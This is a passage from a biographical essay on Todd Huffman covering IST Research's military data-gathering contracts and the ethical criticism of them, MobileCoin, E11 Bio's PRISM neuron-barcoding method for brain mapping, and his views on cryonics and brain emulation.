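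IST's main product was a system called Pulse. At first, IST advertised a question by radio or in print and gave a local number for replies. Free software called EnvayaSMS let an ordinary Android phone receive the texts and forward them over the internet to a server, where staff could sort and map them. IST later added Facebook, online surveys and messaging apps. According to a product listing on G2, one part of Pulse collects material from the web, another sends messages to people, and a third combines the results for analysis.

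IST's customers were mostly military. By May 2012 it had a contract with the coalition's psychological operations task force in Afghanistan to send tailored text messages and gather data on local attitudes. From 2014 to 2017 IST received about $7.8 million from DARPA's Memex project, which developed search tools for investigating human trafficking, among other things. In the podcast *Scott Hourin* (Voices From The Edge, 2015), the company introduced a new employee hired to manage "information operations" from planning to deployment. In 2018 the US Army signed a five-year contract worth $48.3 million.

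In 2020, IST announced a $66 million contract that would begin by supporting American special forces in Africa. Poulson found in procurement records that the contract had a ceiling of about $316 million, of which the government had committed $55.4 million by May 2023. He also obtained an order under the contract for a "Tactical Information Warfare Kit" and a year of location data from mobile phones. It is unclear whether Huffman was still at IST by then, so these sales are better evidence of what the company became than of his own work.

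In early 2021 the private equity firm Carlyle bought IST and merged it with Two Six Labs, another government technology contractor, to form Two Six Technologies. Paterson had left by September.

### The case for the work and the case against it

Huffman's interviewer in 2012 asked, in effect, why a cryonicist would go to a war zone when many cryonicists worry about the risk of taking a flight. Huffman answered that "global instabilities" threatened the future that futurists hoped for. He said that cryonics depends on scientific and cultural progress, so somebody has to understand and deal with the causes of violence. An "insular and myopic" futurist community, he said, did not deserve such a future and would not achieve it.

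The first part of this is hard to dispute, since a frozen patient needs a functioning society for decades or centuries. But it supports reducing instability, and doesn't show that gathering data alongside an army does that. CNI Technical Services described one case where sharing information did help. In 2006, before Huffman joined, UN engineers showed village elders a satellite picture of a planned road that would run over their cemetery, having told them what the picture was for, and the elders chose to move the graves.

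Weinberger's main objection is that the organisers of More Eyes didn't tell participants that the programme was meant to supply the military with intelligence. She concludes that it was "recruiting unwitting spies". The white paper describes how a villager's report of an attack on a convoy might direct a drone to the place and lead to a strike. The programme's documents also warned that foreign-looking phones could bring threats from insurgents, so the planners knew that taking part might be dangerous. An unnamed scientist on the project told Weinberger that laptops it had bought for provincial officials could be accessed remotely.

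In *How DARPA Funded Mass Surveillance in Afghanistan*, Shorrock goes further and presents the programme's slides as a plan for surveillance of a whole country. That description better fits a sister programme, Nexus 7, which drew on National Security Agency intercepts. The More Eyes trials mostly relied on people choosing to answer questions, though their answers could still reach the military. Poulson cites UnityNet, a programme inspired by the Taj that also began with white information. Its intelligence funders steered it towards the other kinds, and it closed in 2011 amid concern that this had put people in the field at risk.

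Warner told Poulson that the Synergy Strike Force never technically took part in More Eyes, although MindTel was closely involved. The distinction would have meant little to an Afghan, because many people worked on both and lived in the same guest house. Warner's better defence is that he refused a security clearance on principle and wanted information that everyone could use. But village elders near the border knew him only as an American businessman, and he told Pacific Standard that a commander would call his work there "preparation of the battle space".

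Paterson didn't respond to Poulson. Huffman replied only in January 2024, because Poulson had sent the original questions to the wrong address. His recorded objection was to the article's subtitle, which linked IST's network to the firm that trained the killers of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He had a point, since the link consisted of three executives shared by that firm and one of IST's subcontractors. Poulson's note on the exchange contains no reply from Huffman about More Eyes.

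### MobileCoin

MobileCoin, which started in 2017, develops a cryptocurrency for payments by phone. Its designers used cryptography to hide the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, whereas Bitcoin's public ledger lets anyone follow money from one address to another. The messaging app Signal began testing payments in the currency in 2021.

Some accounts call Huffman an adviser to MobileCoin, while others call him a co-founder who sat on the board. Constellation Research's biography lists 3Scan, IST Research, E11 Bio and the BIL conference as his co-founded ventures, but not MobileCoin. The omission isn't conclusive, but "adviser" is the safer description. It is also unclear what he did for the company.

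## E11 Bio, Episteme and his views on brain emulation

After 3Scan, Huffman returned to mapping the connections between neurons, the problem that had drawn him to the knife-edge microscope. He co-founded E11 Bio, a non-profit in Alameda, California, that develops tools for mapping whole mammalian brains. It was among the first focused research organizations, which are non-profit teams that donors fund for a fixed period to build one scientific tool or dataset.

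Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organization model in September 2020. Schmidt Futures (2021), the philanthropy that backed the idea, argued that some research needs the scale and single purpose of a startup but can't produce the short-term profits investors want. Such an organization therefore has a chief executive and a full-time team, like a startup, but works for the public benefit. Convergent Research, a non-profit created in 2021 to launch these organizations, has raised almost $400 million and started almost a dozen of them, according to its *About us* page.

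Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* dates E11's founding to 2021, and Schmidt Futures announced the organization that October. But E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* gives 2022 as the launch date. The founders most likely set it up in 2021 and began work the next year.

### Founder, adviser and after

Huffman's own role at E11 is harder to date. Some accounts call him a co-founder and former chief executive, while LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, an undated entry in a public database, lists him as chief executive. By 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that runs events on emerging technology, described him as co-founder and senior adviser. Constellation Research's *Constellation's Connected Enterprise 2023*, a conference list from the same year, gives his title as president of Mosaic Society and doesn't mention E11 beside his name.

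Andrew Payne, a biotechnologist who had worked on mapping neural circuits at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been chief executive since then. Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains*, credits Payne with launching E11 in 2022. These accounts are consistent if Huffman led the organisation while it was being set up, then handed over to Payne and stayed on as an adviser. Huffman was still involved in December 2024, when Payne, in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, listed him as a team member and thanked him for comments on a draft.

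By November 2026, E11 Bio's *Meet the Team* page named four co-founders, including Payne but not Huffman. The page lists current staff, so his absence suggests that he had left but is little evidence of whether he was a founder.

Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026* lists Huffman as a speaker from "Episteme". A research company of that name recruits scientists whose ideas have stalled in universities and industry, funds their work and helps them turn it into businesses. Its launch statement lists computational neuroscience among its fields, as a way to restore people's ability to move and speak. That field would suit Huffman, but the statement doesn't name him, so only the shared name and this plausible fit link him to the company. His position at Episteme is unknown. Foresight Institute's *Todd Huffman* gives the title of his 2026 talk as "Neuronal Projections (Pun Intended)",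 where a projection can be either a forecast or a nerve fibre running from one part of the brain to another.

### Why tracing goes wrong

To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope and stack the images. Software then follows each neuron by matching its outline in one slice to an outline in the next. A thin axon is a small grey blob among many others, so the software sometimes merges two neurons into one or splits one neuron into pieces. A lost slice causes more trouble because it interrupts the trace of every neuron that passed through it.

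The MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain had both problems. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the map's largest section needed more than a million human corrections to yield about 1,500 checked neurons. The MICrONS team had to divide the volume and reconstruct the parts separately because slices were missing.

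Correcting these errors is the main expense. Payne's roadmap adapts estimates from the Wellcome Trust for mapping one mouse brain by electron microscopy: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells with software, and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the result. Payne says checking accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total, but on these figures its share ranges from 86 per cent to about 95 per cent.

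### Barcodes and swelling gel

E11 labels each neuron so that software can recognise it wherever it reappears. In 2007 a Harvard team did something similar by having neurons produce random mixtures of four fluorescent proteins, which gave about 90 distinguishable colours. That is far too few for a brain with millions of neurons. RNA barcodes offer many more combinations, but they don't fill the cell, so they can't show its shape.

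E11 and its partners combined the two ideas in a method called PRISM. They made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag attached, and packaged the gene for each version in a harmless virus. They then injected the mixture into a living mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Each neuron that took up viruses received a random selection and made the corresponding proteins, which spread through its branches. Since each tag is either present or absent, the number of possible barcodes is

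2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143,

leaving out the case in which a neuron has no tags at all.

At least three weeks later, the researchers killed the mouse, fixed its brain with a chemical preservative and cut it into slices 50 micrometres thick. They then used expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. They soaked each slice in a solution containing sodium acrylate, a close relative of the absorbent material in nappies, and the solution set into a gel throughout the tissue. Heat and detergent then loosened the tissue while its proteins stayed anchored in the gel. In water, the gel's negatively charged chains repelled one another, and the slice swelled to five times its original length, width and thickness.

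If a microscope can separate two points 250 nanometres apart, fivefold swelling lets it separate points that were originally 50 nanometres apart. Each voxel in the PRISM images covers 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres of the original tissue, about 1/4,000 the volume of a voxel from the knife-edge microscope. That is fine enough to show thin axons and locate synapses.

To read the barcodes, the team washed the slice with antibodies. Each antibody sticks to one tag, and a fluorescent dye makes it visible. A microscope can tell only a few dyes apart at once, so the team stained for a few tags, took pictures, stripped off the antibodies with heat and stained for the next few. Twelve rounds of imaging covered all 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.

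The software uses the barcodes twice. When it draws the boundaries between cells, it uses a change of barcode to identify touching shapes that belong to different neurons. It then joins broken fragments that lie near each other and have matching barcodes. This second step can bridge a damaged patch because it compares the barcodes on either side and doesn't need a continuous path between them.

### From the 2023 talk to PRISM

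Huffman presented this approach at a Foresight workshop on whole brain emulation in 2023. According to Foresight's summary, he reported that E11 had found the projections of labelled neurons up to three millimetres from the injection site without examining the tissue in between. Such a match would show where a neuron starts and where one of its branches ends, but not its route or its other connections along the way. He also set a target of making brain mapping a hundred times faster and cheaper within five years.

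E11's published results cover much shorter distances. Park and colleagues normally compared fragments within a few tens of micrometres of each other, because a wider search is more likely to include different neurons with the same barcode. They bridged small gaps in real tissue and simulated gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres. Matches over longer distances are more believable when few neurons carry labels. That may have been the case in the experiments Huffman described, but Foresight's summary gives no error rate.

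The team released PRISM in full in October 2025, with a sample of about 0.01 cubic millimetres, or about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The sample contained 298 cell bodies, of which 146 had a barcode, and 80 per cent of those barcodes were unique. The method detected about nine million synapses, but it could not trace all of the neurons they connect because half the cells were unlabelled.

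Unique labels also become scarcer as the number of cells grows. From the barcodes they observed, Park and colleagues estimated that with about 5,000 labelled cells, only half would have a unique barcode. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using more tags, since each new tag doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty tags would allow about a billion combinations, but fewer will be usable in practice because neurons don't take up the viruses evenly and some receive only one tag.

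In the main accuracy comparison, software using barcodes could follow a labelled neuron about eight times as far before making an error as software given only the shapes of the same neurons. Both used images from the same light microscope, so the result doesn't show that PRISM is eight times better than electron microscopy. In the boundary-drawing step, barcodes cut the number of corrections needed from 1,466 to 690. Joining fragments afterwards reduced errors further.

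This is real progress, but the hundredfold target requires much more. Payne expected light microscopes to cut imaging costs by 90% and more efficient software to cut tracing costs by 90 to 99%. Those savings would reduce the Wellcome Trust's figures to between $38 million and $110 million, not counting human checking. Balwit gives E11's goal as $100 million for a whole mouse brain, so human checking would have to be almost eliminated.

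In December 2024 Payne again predicted a mouse connectome within five years, which moved the deadline to the end of 2029. He planned to increase the volume imaged about tenfold each year. In July 2026, E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* still presented the 10-million-cubic-micrometre sample that E11 had first previewed in 2024. E11 may have larger samples that it hasn't released, but its public results were behind Payne's schedule.

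The PRISM paper lists Huffman among its 27 authors, with E11 as his affiliation. E11 credits Sung Yun Park with leading the data acquisition, Arlo Sheridan the tracing software, Kathleen Leeper the barcodes and Sven Truckenbrodt the expansion work. It doesn't name Huffman as the leader of any part. He deserves credit for helping to start E11 and advising it, but the evidence doesn't support calling him PRISM's inventor.

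### Brains as historical records

In 2003 Huffman saw cryonics as a backup for his own survival. By 2012 he considered the usual picture of biological revival "a bit naive and self-centered", he told Alcor's magazine, because people and society would be dramatically different by the time anyone was revived. He thought preserved brains would more likely become subjects for "cognitive archeology", in which future researchers would study the first-person perspectives recorded in the circuitry to learn about history and culture. He considered this worth contributing to even if he never saw the future himself.

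He planned to discuss revival that October at Alcor's fortieth-anniversary conference, in a talk on the large-scale structure of neurons and its relevance to cryonics. He also gave a talk on 3Scan's microscopy, "Wide and Deep," at a Humanity+ conference in San Francisco that year.

His argument against revival is incomplete. A very different society might have less reason to revive anyone, and a revived person might struggle to live in it, but neither problem makes revival technically impossible. In the same issue of the magazine, the economist James Miller argued that advanced artificial intelligence could make the world so rich that reviving Alcor's patients would cost almost nothing.

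Huffman also said he didn't know what form the archaeology would take, which affects whether the person could be said to survive. If researchers only extracted facts, such as which faces a person recognised, the person would still be dead. But if they rebuilt a working first-person perspective, the result would be close to an emulation, and whether the person had survived would again be an open question.

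Either version assumes that the circuitry records a person's experience, that the record survives preservation, and that somebody will want to read it.

The best support for the assumption about circuitry comes from a model of the fruit fly's visual system that Balwit describes. Researchers took the model's connections from a real connectome and trained it to detect motion by adjusting other properties, such as the strength of each connection. Its simulated neurons then behaved much like real ones. But the researchers already knew what the circuit was for, and flies in general detect motion. Reading one individual's memories is harder, because nobody would know in advance what the circuit had stored. Patrick Mineault, a neurotechnologist whom Balwit quotes, objects that synapses turn over and that a connection's strength isn't always clear from its shape.

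A map can also record molecules, as PRISM does with five synaptic proteins, and these may help estimate how strong a connection was. No one has yet shown that this works for memories. A 2025 expert panel, recorded in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, was still asking how anyone might decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Huffman's assumption is reasonable because learning changes synapses, but the wiring alone may not be enough.

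When Huffman gave the interview, it was also unclear whether the record survives preservation. Alcor believed that its methods could preserve the connections under good conditions, but its 2012 conference programme included a talk by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung on how to test this. In its report on Fred Chamberlain's case, published in the same issue as Huffman's profile, Alcor admitted that staff could not tell how evenly the protective solution had spread by the end of the procedure. The skin around Chamberlain's jaw had turned white, a sign of ice. Huffman advised members to befriend other cryonicists, because volunteers do much of the work and try harder for people they care about.

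Archaeologists can learn from damaged remains, so his version can tolerate more damage than revival can. Memories might still be readable in a brain with some broken connections, while reviving the patient would require repairing those connections. But damage that erased the differences between strong and weak synapses could ruin the record even if the wiring looked intact.

E11's barcodes would not help researchers read the brains Alcor already stores. Neurons have to make the tagged proteins while they are alive, and those in PRISM's mice had at least three weeks to do so. Researchers would have to trace a frozen patient's neurons by shape, or with molecules already in the tissue. PRISM could still help indirectly, by showing in animals how wiring relates to memory.

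Huffman has a fair case that historians would want to read these brains. Diaries and films record what people chose to express, and a brain might hold much that they never wrote down. Alcor had only 110 patients in April 2012, so each would be a rare source, though people who choose cryonics are not a typical sample of their time.

The cost is a more serious objection. Payne cites an estimate that later mouse connectomes might eventually cost as little as $10 million each. A human brain has roughly 1,400 times as many neurons, so at the same price per neuron a human connectome would cost about $14 billion, which few historians will ever have. Prices might keep falling, as they did for reading genomes, and patients can stay in liquid nitrogen in the meantime, but somebody has to pay to store them. Future people would have an archaeological reason to read the brains, but that gives people today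 little reason to pay for the storage.

### Intermediate goals

By 2023 Huffman was thinking about how to pay for the research. According to Foresight's summary of his talk, E11 wanted to find ways to justify whole brain emulation through intermediate goals. Emulation is too distant and expensive for most funders to support for its own sake, so each step towards it has to be useful in some other way. The summary doesn't list the goals, but Convergent Research's page on E11 includes several that would fit, such as therapies for brain disorders and better brain–computer interfaces.

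This is consistent with what he said in 2012. Reading a brain as a historical record and running it as software would both require a detailed map, so a cheaper way to make one would help with either. A mouse connectome would also be valuable to neuroscience even if emulation turned out to be impossible.

The risk is that E11's intermediate goals will displace emulation. 3Scan began with brain mapping and ended up imaging tumours, because drug companies would pay for that and its microscope did it well. E11 faces less commercial pressure because it depends on donors instead of customers. But donors may also prefer a treatment for Alzheimer's disease to an emulation, and developing one might require mapping much less than a whole brain.
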